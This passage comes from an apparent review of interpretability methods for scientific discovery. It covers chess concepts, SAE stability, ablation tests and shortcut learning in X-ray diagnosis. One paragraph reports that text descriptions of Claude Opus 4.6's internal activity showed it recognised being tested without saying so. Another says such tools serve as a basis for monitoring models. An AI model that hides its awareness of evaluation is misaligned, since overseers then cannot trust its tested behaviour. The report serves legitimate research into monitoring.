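The journal gives the fourth player's improvement as 6%, but the puzzle counts give nine percentage points. The reported standard error is also too small. Across 13 concepts, the average gain was 0.85 puzzles, with a reported standard error of 0.12. Performance rose on eight concepts, fell on two and stayed the same on three. Since the gains are whole numbers of puzzles that add up to 11, the standard error must be at least 0.3. This puts the average gain less than three standard errors from zero, compared with seven using the published figure, though the result may still be statistically significant.

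All four players improved, which is encouraging, but there was no control group and the improvement may have other explanations. The later puzzles may have been easier by chance, since the researchers divided them at random and each player saw only about a dozen. Studying AlphaZero's solutions may also have encouraged players to consider unusual moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think world champions would be less affected, because they already look for unusual ideas.

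A control would have been fairly easy to add. Because each player studied different concepts, the final test could have included puzzles on concepts that only the other players had studied. If a player improved just as much on those, the improvement would not have been specific to the concepts that player had studied. The researchers had already used a similar control with the student networks.

The puzzles contain ideas that surprised experts. In one, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a sensible square, e3. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop from g5, provoking Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreated to e3. The advanced pawn leaves Black's king exposed, and White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out ahead, whereas White would be losing without the pawn on h6.

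A second puzzle for the same concept involves a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. Schut and colleagues describe the common idea as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive purposes. That description could apply to much strong chess, and they admit that the exact connection between the puzzles is not obvious. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two, so people may be able to learn part of a pattern from examples before anyone can name it. With so few puzzles, it is equally possible that the player learned two separate tricks.

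### Establishing that a feature is new

Researchers usually begin with a literature search, which can fail when others have used a different name. The names TAF and SARIFA share no words. The first study of SARIFA in colon cancer appeared in 2021, the same year as TAF, so even a perfect search might have missed one or the other by a few months. The 2026 meta-analysis searched for "SARIFA" by name, and its 12 studies include neither the paper that introduced TAF nor the one that tested pathologists on it. That is reasonable for a review of one definition, but a search for novelty has to cover descriptions of the pattern as well as its names.

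Asking practitioners can uncover knowledge that nobody has published. Researchers should ask experts what they look for before showing them the feature, because a feature can seem obvious once someone has pointed it out. Ludwig and Mullainathan did this when they asked public defenders which aspects of appearance affect judges. Even then, experts may leave out a cue they use, and a small panel can miss what colleagues elsewhere know. The four chess grandmasters called some ideas "something new", but they were commenting on solutions they had just seen, and other chess analysts may already have known the ideas.

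Databases allow researchers to check thousands of features at once, but gaps in them make known biology look new, as with the protein that lacked its Nudix label. Suppose 95 of a network's 100 features describe known biology and five are new. If the database covers 60% of the known biology, it will match 57 features and leave 43 unmatched, of which only five are discoveries. A database can also make a new pattern look known, if the pattern happens to fit a broad label. This error is harder to notice, because researchers who study only unmatched features will never look at that pattern.

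A network's representation can be compared with human concepts in much the same way, and a poor match is just as ambiguous. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different chess network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers but only 50–65% in deeper ones. The deeper layers may contain ideas that people lack, or they may encode familiar ideas in a form the test could not detect.

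Comparing a feature with human behaviour, as the novelty score for chess does, avoids the problem of names. But people's behaviour does not always show what they know. A grandmaster may understand a sacrifice but avoid it because it is too risky to calculate with the clock running, so it would be missing from the games even though it is not new. In the mug-shot study, by contrast, judges' decisions were related to how heavy a defendant's face looked, so a comparison with their behaviour would have counted the feature as known, although hardly any of the practitioners had mentioned it.

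## Checking that the reading describes the network

Experts may give a feature a clear name and agree that it is new, even though the network does not use it. They work from examples, which can share a pattern that has no effect on the network's predictions. Researchers can test whether the pattern has an effect by running experiments on the network itself. These cost far less than experiments on cells or patients, so it makes sense to do them first.

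### Removing a feature and amplifying it

In the earlier example of networks that read chest X-rays, the representations contained information about race, but removing it hardly changed the diagnoses. An invented network shows how this can happen. Its representation has two numbers, x₁ and x₂. The first is the patient's age, and the network's prediction is 2x₂. A probe would recover age perfectly from x₁, although x₁ has no effect on the prediction.

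Researchers call the removal of a feature *ablation*. If d is the feature's direction, scaled to a length of 1, they replace the representation x with

x − (x · d) d

This leaves nothing along d and does not change the rest. For age, d is (1, 0), so a representation of (3, 4) becomes (0, 4) and the prediction stays at 8. Researchers often set the feature to its average value instead of zero, because zero may be unusual (few patients are newborn). To *amplify* a feature, they add a multiple of d. Either change might disturb the output only because the later layers have never received such numbers, so researchers repeat the test with a random direction as a control.

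The 2026 protein study *RumiFold* includes tests of this kind. Its model, also called RumiFold, is a language model that predicts a protein's shape and then answers questions about the protein. As it predicts the shape, it stores a set of numbers for each amino acid, which it later uses to answer the questions.

The researchers took 1,448 enzymes that the model had called catalytic, meaning able to speed up a chemical reaction. When they replaced the amino acids that do the chemistry, along with their close neighbours, the model no longer called 32% of the enzymes catalytic. Replacing the same number of random amino acids changed the answer for only 3%. They then kept the altered sequences but put back the original stored numbers for the catalytic amino acids. This recovered 90% of the lost answers, compared with 3% when they put back the numbers for other amino acids. Restoring an answer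 is more convincing evidence than removing one, because far fewer changes can do it.

To test amplification, they calculated a direction for each of five functions by subtracting the average stored numbers of proteins without the function from the average for proteins with it. They then added each direction to the stored numbers of about 2,600 proteins that lacked the function. The model then listed RNA binding for 76% of proteins, calcium binding for 46% and ATP binding for 9%. Adding a random direction of the same size never had this effect.

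However, the change was imprecise. The model still listed only 14% to 57% of the functions it had listed for the proteins before, compared with 84% to 89% with a random direction. Amplification shows that a direction can influence the answer, but strong amplification may create a representation that no real protein would produce.

Removal gave a much weaker result. In a test of nine functions, 88% of proteins kept the right answer after the researchers removed the function's direction. Restoring the direction showed that it does matter for some proteins. When the researchers wiped the stored numbers that carry a protein's content and restored only that direction, the network recovered the right answer for 19% of proteins, compared with none when they restored a random direction instead. The network probably records each function in several places, so the answer can survive the loss of one.

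Gradients have the same problem when the output is saturated and removing either of two inputs alone makes no difference. The remedy is to remove an input together with its likely backups. In one protein-cutting enzyme, removing two amino acids at once lowered the model's score for catalytic activity by 3.4 times the sum of their separate effects.

Ablation can also test the explanations a model writes. RumiFold can write out evidence before it predicts a protein's function, for example that the protein "binds zinc at Cys 14". Erasing the model's stored numbers for the amino acids it cited left the statement unchanged 93% of the time. Adding the model's own observations to its prompt worsened its predictions of function by as much as adding observations about a different protein did. The researchers treat these statements as a guide to what the model associates with a protein, but not as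 evidence of how it reaches an answer.

To test a whole SAE, researchers can feed its reconstruction back into the network and measure how much the output changes. When the RumiFold team did this for 300 proteins, the F1 score for predicted functions fell only from 0.781 to 0.774. The features together therefore preserve nearly everything the predictions depend on. The team did not ablate individual features, so any one of them could still be irrelevant to the predictions.

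### Repeating the method on an untrained network

A saliency map of a chest X-ray can look convincing because it follows the outlines of the heart and ribs. A method that only traced outlines would produce such a map for any network, including one that had learned nothing. Researchers can test for this by replacing the network's weights with random numbers and drawing the map again. If the new map looks the same as the original, the original does not show what the network learned.

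Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, credit this check to Adebayo and colleagues, whose 2018 work concerned saliency maps, and apply it to SAEs. They used language models from the Pythia family with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. They trained SAEs on the normal models and on three kinds of untrained one:

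- the model as it was before training began
- the trained model with every weight replaced by a random number, drawn to match the original weights in average and spread
- the same, but keeping the trained vectors that represent individual words

As a control, they also gave the trained model a new random vector each time a word appeared, so no word had a consistent representation.

For 100 features from each SAE, another language model wrote a description of each feature and then judged whether the words marked in a passage activated it. In the largest model tested, the scores for the trained and untrained versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. An SAE can therefore yield thousands of accurately described features from a network that has learned nothing.

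The likely reason is that the input already has a structure. Random weights scramble the vector for "insulin", but they scramble it in a similar way each time, so an SAE can still find a feature for that word. Heap and colleagues measured how far each feature depended on particular words using entropy:

H = −Σ p_w log₂ p_w

where p_w is the share of the feature's total activity that falls on word w. A feature that responds only to "insulin" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight words has an entropy of 3. In trained models, entropy rose in the later layers, as one would expect if the features became more abstract. In untrained models it was lower and did not show this rise. High entropy is not enough by itself, because the control had high entropy too. A feature is more likely to reflect learning if people can describe it and it does not simply stand for one word.

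Other results do show a difference between trained and untrained networks. Heap and colleagues cite work by Bricken and colleagues in which description scores clearly separated trained single-layer models from untrained ones. In Heap and colleagues' own results, the gap was wider for smaller models. They also cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from untrained ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is a special case, because most words are rare and each already has a meaning, whereas a useful chess idea such as a fork need not be rare. They also accept that an SAE may be describing an untrained network faithfully if the network only passes on the structure of its input.

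DNA and proteins probably lie between language and chess. An SAE could find a feature for cysteine in an untrained protein model, but a feature for cysteines that form a chemical bridge depends on the rest of the sequence. If a feature also appears in an untrained network, it may still be a real pattern in the data, but the trained network's success isn't evidence that the pattern matters.

In November 2026, *RumiFold* reported a similar-sounding comparison, but between a trained and an untrained SAE. The researchers trained an SAE on the protein model's stored numbers and labelled a feature only if it predicted a known protein property better than an untrained SAE of the same size could. By this rule, they labelled 13.7% of the features, against 1.1% for the untrained SAE. Both SAEs received numbers from the trained protein model, so the result shows that training the SAE made a difference,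 but not that training the protein model did.

The earlier figure for ESMC, 21.3%, is more useful for that purpose. ESMC supplies RumiFold's input, so many of the familiar patterns were already present in that input. RumiFold seems to have added detail about where the chemistry happens. Of 69 kinds of active site, 7 had their own feature in ESMC, 13 had one in RumiFold before its last round of training on protein functions, and 19 had one afterwards.

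### Running the method again

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the same layer of a small Pythia model. Both SAEs had 32,768 features and received the same data in the same order, differing only in their random starting weights.

Paulo and Belrose paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of the features qualified, even though this fairly loose threshold allows angles of up to about 46 degrees. In a larger SAE for the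 language model Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, 30% qualified.

Even with nine runs, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight. If every feature had the same independent 42% chance of appearing in each of the other runs, only about 1% (0.58⁸) would have been missing from all eight. Some features must therefore appear in nearly every run, while others depend heavily on the random start.

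Some of the unmatched features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. Its nearest counterpart in the other SAE pointed in an almost unrelated direction, with a similarity of 0.10. A scientist who trains one SAE may therefore miss patterns that a second would reveal. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up a representation, but not a complete list of the features the network "truly" uses.

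Overlap was greater between SAEs with the older penalty on active features than between Top-K SAEs. Previous studies of the language model GPT-2, which used smaller SAEs of the older design, had found more than 90% of features in common. Longer training also increased the overlap, while adding features reduced it.

Another option is to build stability into training. Paulo and Belrose cite work by Marks and colleagues, who improved Top-K SAEs by training two at once and pushing them towards similar features. This may produce better features, but the similarity is no longer independent evidence, so a researcher would have to train a second pair to check whether a feature recurs.

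Some researchers now propose studying the network's own units instead, which removes the need for an SAE. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread the early evidence for superposition. Researchers had been able to interpret almost no units in the last layer of InceptionV1, a well-known image network. Cammarata reports that with later improvements in network design, and no change in size or training data, 99% to 100% of the units in that layer are easy to interpret. The essay presents this as a working hypothesis. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) make a similar case for language models. Cammarata and Tigges both work at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools.

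In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used single units to change a language model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Single units also detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. If these results extend to scientific models, the instability of SAEs will matter less, because everyone who studies the same network can examine the same units. But a network retrained from a different starting point will have different units, so a researcher would still need to check whether the feature reappears there.

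### Features that split or have gaps

A single feature in a small SAE may become several narrower ones in a larger SAE, which researchers call *feature splitting*. This can make an important pattern look minor. Suppose removing a feature for "binds a metal" changes the prediction for 40% of proteins. If the feature splits into four, each active in a quarter of those proteins, removing any one changes the prediction for only 10% of proteins. A researcher who ranks features by their average effect might then overlook all four.

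*Feature absorption* is harder to notice. Paulo and Belrose give an example from Chanin and colleagues in which one feature responds to words that start with L and another to the word "lion". The first should also be active for "lion", but it may not be, because the second already encodes that the word starts with L.

The penalty on active features encourages this. Suppose "starts with L" has the direction (1, 0) and everything else about "lion" has the direction (0, 1), so the word's representation is (1, 1). Two separate features, each with a strength of 1, rebuild it exactly, with a penalty of 2λ. A single "lion" feature with the direction (0.71, 0.71) and a strength of 1.41 also rebuilds it, with a penalty of 1.41λ. A Top-K SAE has no such penalty, but using one feature instead of two frees a place among the K active features.

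The description "starts with L" then has an exception that the feature's strongest examples don't show. In a protein model, a feature for calcium binding might be inactive for one family of calcium-binding proteins because that family has its own feature. Researchers could wrongly conclude that the network had not recognised the family. To find such gaps, they can train a probe for calcium binding on the original representation and look for proteins where the probe detects it but the feature is inactive. If another feature is active in those proteins and its direction overlaps with the calcium feature's, absorption is a likely explanation.

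Absorption does not seem to be the main cause of the differences between runs. Paulo and Belrose found no sign of it in their SAEs, although they warn that the available test was designed for a different part of the network. Overlap between runs also changed with the training settings in ways we would not expect if absorption were the main cause.

### When a network has a single correct set of features

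If different SAEs divide up a representation differently, there may be no correct division to find. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, work out when there would be one. Peng also led the position paper that defends SAEs as a tool for discovery. The theory assumes that every representation is a sum of a few features:

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

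Here a₁ to a_M are directions, the z's are the strengths of the features for input x, and at most K of the M strengths are above zero. The directions must also be distinct enough that, for some fixed γ above 0,

‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

for every list v with at most 2K non-zero entries, where A is the table of directions. This prevents two different short lists of features from producing the same representation. If they did, the difference between the lists would have at most 2K non-zero entries, and A would turn it into zero.

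In the earlier two-unit protein example, the three directions are 120 degrees apart, so equal amounts of all three cancel out. The condition holds if each protein has at most one of the three properties, because v then has at most two non-zero entries, but it fails if proteins can have two, because v can then include all three directions.

Under these assumptions, and if the inputs contain enough different combinations of features, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg prove that no other set of directions meeting the same condition can describe every input exactly with fewer than K features at a time. A set with fewer than M directions would need at least 2K features for some inputs. For example, a single feature for "zinc-binding membrane protein" can replace two features when a protein has both properties. But describing a zinc-binding protein outside the membrane would take that feature plus another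 to cancel the membrane part.

A second theorem covers SAEs too small to hold all M features. With a suitable limit on the number of active features, such an SAE should recover the features that are most common in its training data, and a larger SAE should keep those and add rarer ones. Two features that always occur together are an exception, because nothing in the data could separate them.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg tested these predictions on two large models that turn text into representations, using SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features. In SAEs with around 4,000 features, about 70% of the features had a match in all five larger sizes. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features. For principal component analysis, the overlap was mostly 0% and never more than 15%. They also followed three hierarchies, including places and biological species, and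 found the best matches at every level in the two largest sizes. Some broad features disappeared at medium sizes and came back in larger SAEs, so splitting may partly result from using SAEs that are too small.

These results are compatible with the instability that Paulo and Belrose found, because a very large SAE can contain nearly all the features of a small one while most of its other features vary from run to run. Paulo and Belrose also found that the most frequently active features tended to recur in every run and the rarest tended not to recur, as the theory predicts. But many of their unmatched features were active more often than the shared ones, which the theory does not explain.

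The theory is more reassuring about common features than about rare ones, and a pattern that scientists have overlooked may well be rare. The theory also describes only what a representation contains, so a stable feature still needs an ablation test to check whether the network uses it.

### Describing internal activity in sentences

Some newer methods produce a written description directly from a representation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces Anthropic's *natural language autoencoder*, which starts with two copies of the language model under study. One copy turns the representation into text, and the other reconstructs the representation from the text alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions.

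This training doesn't explicitly reward the text for being true, so the two copies could in principle end up using wording that encodes the right numbers but misleads a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training in all three models they tested. In checks on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, some descriptions indicated that the model had recognised it was being tested, although its answers didn't mention this. The researchers confirmed their case studies with independent methods, such as changing the prompt.

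Another Anthropic tool, the Jacobian lens, uses gradients averaged over many positions in a text to list words for the concepts a model represents partway through its calculation. Some positions are noisy enough to spoil the average. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present preliminary work on an improved version that mostly discards the groups of positions that give poor results and filters out spurious words. An unfamiliar concept could look like noise, so anyone using such a tool to look for something unexpected should check what the filter removed.

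Anthropic's interpretability team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully, by breaking them into readable components and describing how the components interact. Jack Lindsey reported on 3 December 2026, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that a complete account has proved difficult and that the team now gives priority to work that can improve AI safety within about 18 months. Tools that translate internal activity into text are proving more practical, and Anthropic already uses them as a basis for monitoring its models, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's team explained a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

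Giving up on complete explanations matters less for scientific discovery than it might seem, because a scientist needs only one true description of one useful feature. The doubts about reliability still apply, but a scientist has more time to check a description than someone monitoring a model in use. A wrong description of a protein feature may waste a few weeks of laboratory work, but the experiment will usually show the error.

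### A checklist

| Check | What failure looks like |
|---|---|
| Remove the feature together with any likely backups | The prediction changes no more than it does after removing a random direction |
| Amplify the feature | The prediction does not move, or unrelated outputs change just as much |
| Repeat the method on a network with random weights | The maps look the same, or the descriptions score just as well |
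| Train the SAE again from a different random start | No feature in the new run has a similar direction or responds to the same examples |
| Train SAEs of several sizes | The feature breaks into narrower ones, or disappears and does not return |
| Train a probe for the property in the description | The probe detects the property in examples where the feature is silent |
| Replace a written explanation with one for a different input | The model's answer stays the same |

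## Checking that the feature belongs to the world

Even a faithful reading of a network may describe a flaw in its data. If a hospital with unusually sick patients puts a distinctive mark on its X-rays, the mark predicts illness. Ablation would confirm that the network uses the mark, and experts could easily learn to recognise it, even though it has nothing to do with disease.

### X-rays that gave away the hospital

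Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks to find signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays. They used 158,323 images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, and a group of hospitals in Indiana. A network trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUROC of 0.931 on other patients from the same two hospitals, but only 0.815 on patients from Indiana.

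The 0.931 is also higher than the network's score at either hospital alone, which was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. This is possible because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH's. Mount Sinai therefore supplied 91% of the positive images, and the NIH supplied 80% of the negative ones. Rating every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, regardless of how the lungs look, gives an AUROC of 0.861.

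A network can exploit this only if it can tell the hospitals apart. Zech and colleagues trained one that correctly identified the source of more than 99.9% of the images from each of the two hospitals. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Covering the token would not have solved the problem, because other parts of the image also revealed the source. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, the network could identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty from each of 36 regions on average.

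The researchers then built training sets of 20,000 patients in which 5% had pneumonia overall, but changed how the cases were divided between the hospitals:

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUROC at these two hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became a better predictor of pneumonia, the network appeared to improve but did worse on images from Indiana. The Indiana figures are uncertain because only 39 of those images showed pneumonia.

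### Hip fractures and COVID-19

Shortcuts can also arise within one hospital system. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, trained a network on hip X-rays from Mount Sinai's hospitals and clinics. Its AUROC for fractures was 0.78. The researchers then compared the 207 test images with fractures to different sets of images without fractures:

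| How they chose the images without fractures | AUROC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Similar age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also similar body-mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also similar hospital variables, such as scanner and urgency | 0.52 |

The last figure is close to chance, so there is no sign that the network could detect a fracture. It had apparently learned which patients were likely to have one and how the hospital handled them. The X-rays contained plenty of such information. For example, another model identified the scanner from the image with an AUROC of 1.00.

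Other fracture networks may not work this way. Badgeley and colleagues used a network trained on everyday photographs, reduced its representation of each X-ray to ten numbers, and had only 572 training images with fractures. They also tested a network by Gale and colleagues that first zoomed in on the hip joint and kept much more detail. That network's AUROC was still 0.99 after matching, although they had fewer variables to match on.

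Early in the pandemic, many research groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built similar networks to find out how they worked. Such networks typically learned from positive and negative images that came from different sources, so they could use any difference between the sources to predict the label. Predictive performance fell by half when the researchers tested their networks on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

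Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the edges of the image and the letters that mark left and right. DeGrave and colleagues swapped these letters between a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted odds of COVID-19 fell about 280-fold for the positive image and rose about a million-fold for the negative one. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had as large an effect. This pair of images shows that a mark outside the body can dominate a prediction, but not how much the letters matter overall.

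Collecting all the images in one place does not always prevent such problems. A network that DeGrave and colleagues trained entirely on Valencian X-rays also did badly on images from elsewhere. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) report in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* that a COVID-19 network's AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a second set of patients from the same institution.

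Researchers can look for some shortcuts before they train a diagnostic network. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models that test whether a single property, such as sharpness, separates positive from negative images. Sharpness and contrast each separated them in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* states that enlarging a flawed collection may not help, and names shortcuts as a major reason the first year of COVID-19 research produced so few clinically useful networks.

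### From adjustment to experiment

The easiest test is to adjust for suspected confounders by comparing cases that are alike in them. Zech and colleagues did this by calculating separate scores for each hospital, and the fracture study did it by matching cases. Adjustment can reuse existing data, but it misses unrecorded confounders, and adjusting for the wrong variable can hide a real effect. If smoking causes breathlessness by damaging the lungs, it may look harmless when researchers compare only people with equally damaged lungs.

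Data from another site can expose a confounder that nobody has thought of, provided the confounder is specific to the original site. Some confounders occur everywhere. Zech and colleagues give the example of chest tubes, which doctors use to treat a collapsed lung. A network that detected the tubes might do well at every hospital but miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from other hospitals, so some of the performance that remained on outside data may have come from shortcuts. The studies of race in X-rays had the same weakness, because networks worked across collections but also responded to how staff took the images.

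A new site is more informative if the suspected confounder is absent there or has the opposite relationship to the disease. If the feature fails to replicate at a new site, the result is harder to interpret, because the feature may have been an accident of the original data or may be real but difficult to see with different equipment.

A *preregistered* test of the named feature alone is stronger. Researchers write a definition that people or instruments can apply without the network. Before they see the results, they publish the definition, the outcome, the number of patients and the planned analysis. They then measure the feature in new patients. Any clue that the network used but the definition leaves out can no longer improve the result, unless it influences whoever measures the feature. Fixing the analysis in advance also prevents researchers from trying several analyses and reporting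 the one that works best.

The Monza study of bowel cancer had some of these elements, since pathologists scored the tumour feature themselves without knowing who had survived. Zech and colleagues state that they had no prospective analysis plan, and they added the ranking by hospital after outside review. Their effect is so large that this matters little, though it could matter a great deal for a small effect.

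Even a preregistered association between a feature and an outcome may exist because something else causes both. To show that the feature affects the outcome, researchers have to change it and leave everything else alone, ideally in cases they choose at random. Researchers ran an experiment of this kind when they edited two DNA letters to test BPNet's predictions. Scientists need such an experiment to claim that a feature is a cause, but a well-tested association is enough for diagnosis. A rash helps doctors diagnose measles, although removing the rash would not cure the disease.

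### False findings in a large search

Suppose a sparse autoencoder yields 10,000 features, of which 20 are really related to a disease. Researchers test each one and keep those with a p-value below 0.05, a threshold that an unrelated feature passes 5% of the time. If they have enough patients to detect 80% of the real relationships, they should expect

- real findings: 20 × 0.8 = 16
- false findings: 9,980 × 0.05 = 499

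About 97% of the findings are false, and some will look impressive. With 200 patients and 10,000 independent features unrelated to the disease, at least one feature will almost certainly have a correlation above 0.25 with the disease. Experts who see only that feature may well think of a plausible mechanism.

Splitting the data prevents most of these errors. Researchers search one half of the patients, then test a short list of features on the other half. Features that made the list by chance have no advantage in the second half, because it contains different patients. Suppose researchers keep the 20 strongest candidates, of which 12 are real and eight arose by chance. To allow for testing 20 features, they divide the usual threshold of 0.05 by 20, which gives 0.0025. The expected number of false findings is then 8 × 0.0025 = 0.02, or one in every 50 such studies.

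The short list and the stricter threshold both reduce the number of false findings. If the researchers carried forward all 515 findings and kept the threshold at 0.05, they would get about 25 false findings and 13 real ones.

Splitting the data leaves fewer patients in each half, so the test may miss a weak but real relationship. Researchers could instead test all 10,000 features on all the patients with a threshold of 0.05 / 10,000, or 0.000005, but many real relationships would fail that too. If they do split the data, all the images of one patient must go into the same half, and the network should not have trained on the patients used for the final test. They can also use those patients only once, because testing a new list on them after a disappointing result would give more features an opportunity to pass by chance.

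None of this protects against confounders, which are usually present in both halves of the data. For example, Zech and colleagues' network achieved a misleading AUROC of 0.931 on patients it had never seen.

### Why equally accurate models can disagree

Even without confounders or chance findings, a network's choice of features can be arbitrary. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, study the *Rashomon set*, which contains every model of a given type that predicts almost as well as a reference model:

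error(f) ≤ error(reference) + ε

Here f is a model and ε is the extra error that researchers are willing to accept. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same event. To measure how much a model relies on a feature, Fisher and colleagues scramble that feature's values among the cases and calculate

reliance = error after scrambling / error before scrambling

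A reliance of 1 means that scrambling the feature does not change the error, and 2 means that it doubles the error. The lowest and highest values in the Rashomon set are the least and the most that an accurate model can rely on the feature.

Suppose the activity of two genes, A and B, is identical in every patient. The severity of a disease equals that activity plus random noise, and the activity and the noise each have a variance of 1. A model predicts severity as

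wA + (1 − w)B

where w is between 0 and 1. Because A and B are equal, every value of w gives the same predictions, with an average squared error of 1. But when we scramble A, the model combines one patient's A with another patient's B. The difference between two random patients has a variance of 2, so the error rises to 1 + 2w². The reliance on A is 1 if w is 0, 1.5 if w is 0.5, and 3 if w is 1.

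A biologist who read the model with w = 1 would conclude that gene A is essential and gene B irrelevant, while one who read the equally accurate model with w = 0 would conclude the opposite. The data cannot settle the question, but an experiment that changed one gene at a time could.

Real cancer data have a similar problem. According to *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025), Bontonou and colleagues found that different types of model could classify samples from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection, about equally well even though their top-ranked genes differed substantially. Models could also reach comparable accuracy using lower-ranked genes. The paper links the genes researchers report to the range of training settings they try. One model's top-ranked genes are therefore a poor guide to which genes drive a cancer.

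The amount of disagreement depends on the data. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compares the ranking of features from the best decision tree with a ranking based on at least 10,000 trees that are nearly as good. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones, was 0.71 on a diabetes data set but −0.22 on one called "bank". Using the best 100 trees raised these figures to 0.89 and 0.64. On a third data set tau was only 0.02, but the top five features were mostly the same, so the rankings differed mainly in the less important features.

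If even the lowest reliance on a feature is well above 1, every accurate model of that type relies on it, which is much better evidence than finding that one model does. Fisher and colleagues could calculate the range of reliance for several simpler types of model but left neural networks as an open problem. A researcher can still check how often the feature recurs across many trained networks, though there may be accurate networks without it that training never produces.

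Confounders remain a problem even when models agree. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) measures the importance of variables when accurate models disagree and some confounders are unobserved.

### Whether scientists need to understand the network

These tests examine the feature and not the inner workings of the network. Philosophers disagree about how much the inner workings matter. Emily Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that evidence about the world matters more, in four steps:

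1. Understanding how a model works is different from using it to understand a phenomenon.
2. People can do the latter without knowing every detail of the model.
3. They do need evidence that what drives the model also operates in the world. Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence *link uncertainty*.
4. Equally opaque networks can provide very different amounts of understanding, depending on their link uncertainty.

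For the second and third steps, Sullivan uses Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two kinds of coin on a board stand for two groups of people, and a coin moves if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind. The board ends up segregated even though a coin can stay where most of its neighbours are of the other kind. It makes no difference whether someone moves the coins by hand or writes a program to do it. But the model shows only how segregation could arise. To explain segregation in a real city, researchers need evidence that people there move for this reason.

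For the fourth step, Sullivan compares three networks. One recognises skin cancer in photographs, and doctors already know much about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer. Another, Deep Patient, predicts diseases from medical records but seems to rely partly on doctors' decisions to order tests. The third uses photographs from dating sites to predict whether people describe themselves as gay, with an AUROC of 0.91 for men and 0.83 for women when given five pictures of each person. Its developers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth. But the network also responded to grooming and to the way people pose for profile pictures, which that theory does not explain.

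One objection is that researchers cannot look for the right evidence unless they know what the network uses. Medical knowledge about moles would not help if a skin-cancer network had learned to recognise the rulers that doctors place beside suspicious ones. Sullivan partly accepts this, excluding networks that are opaque even at the highest level from the argument and allowing for the use of saliency maps to detect obvious proxies. In a later paper, Sullivan says that the abstract features a model relies on matter, but its inner details do not. Even on this view, researchers still need a faithful reading of which features the network uses.

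Other critics say that Sullivan's argument works only for a weak kind of understanding, and that explaining a phenomenon with a model requires a better grasp of the model itself. Sullivan has since argued, in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, that the worse the consequences of an error would be, the stronger the outside evidence must be and the more transparent the model must be. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, treats networks as phenomenological models, which describe regularities without necessarily representing what produces them.

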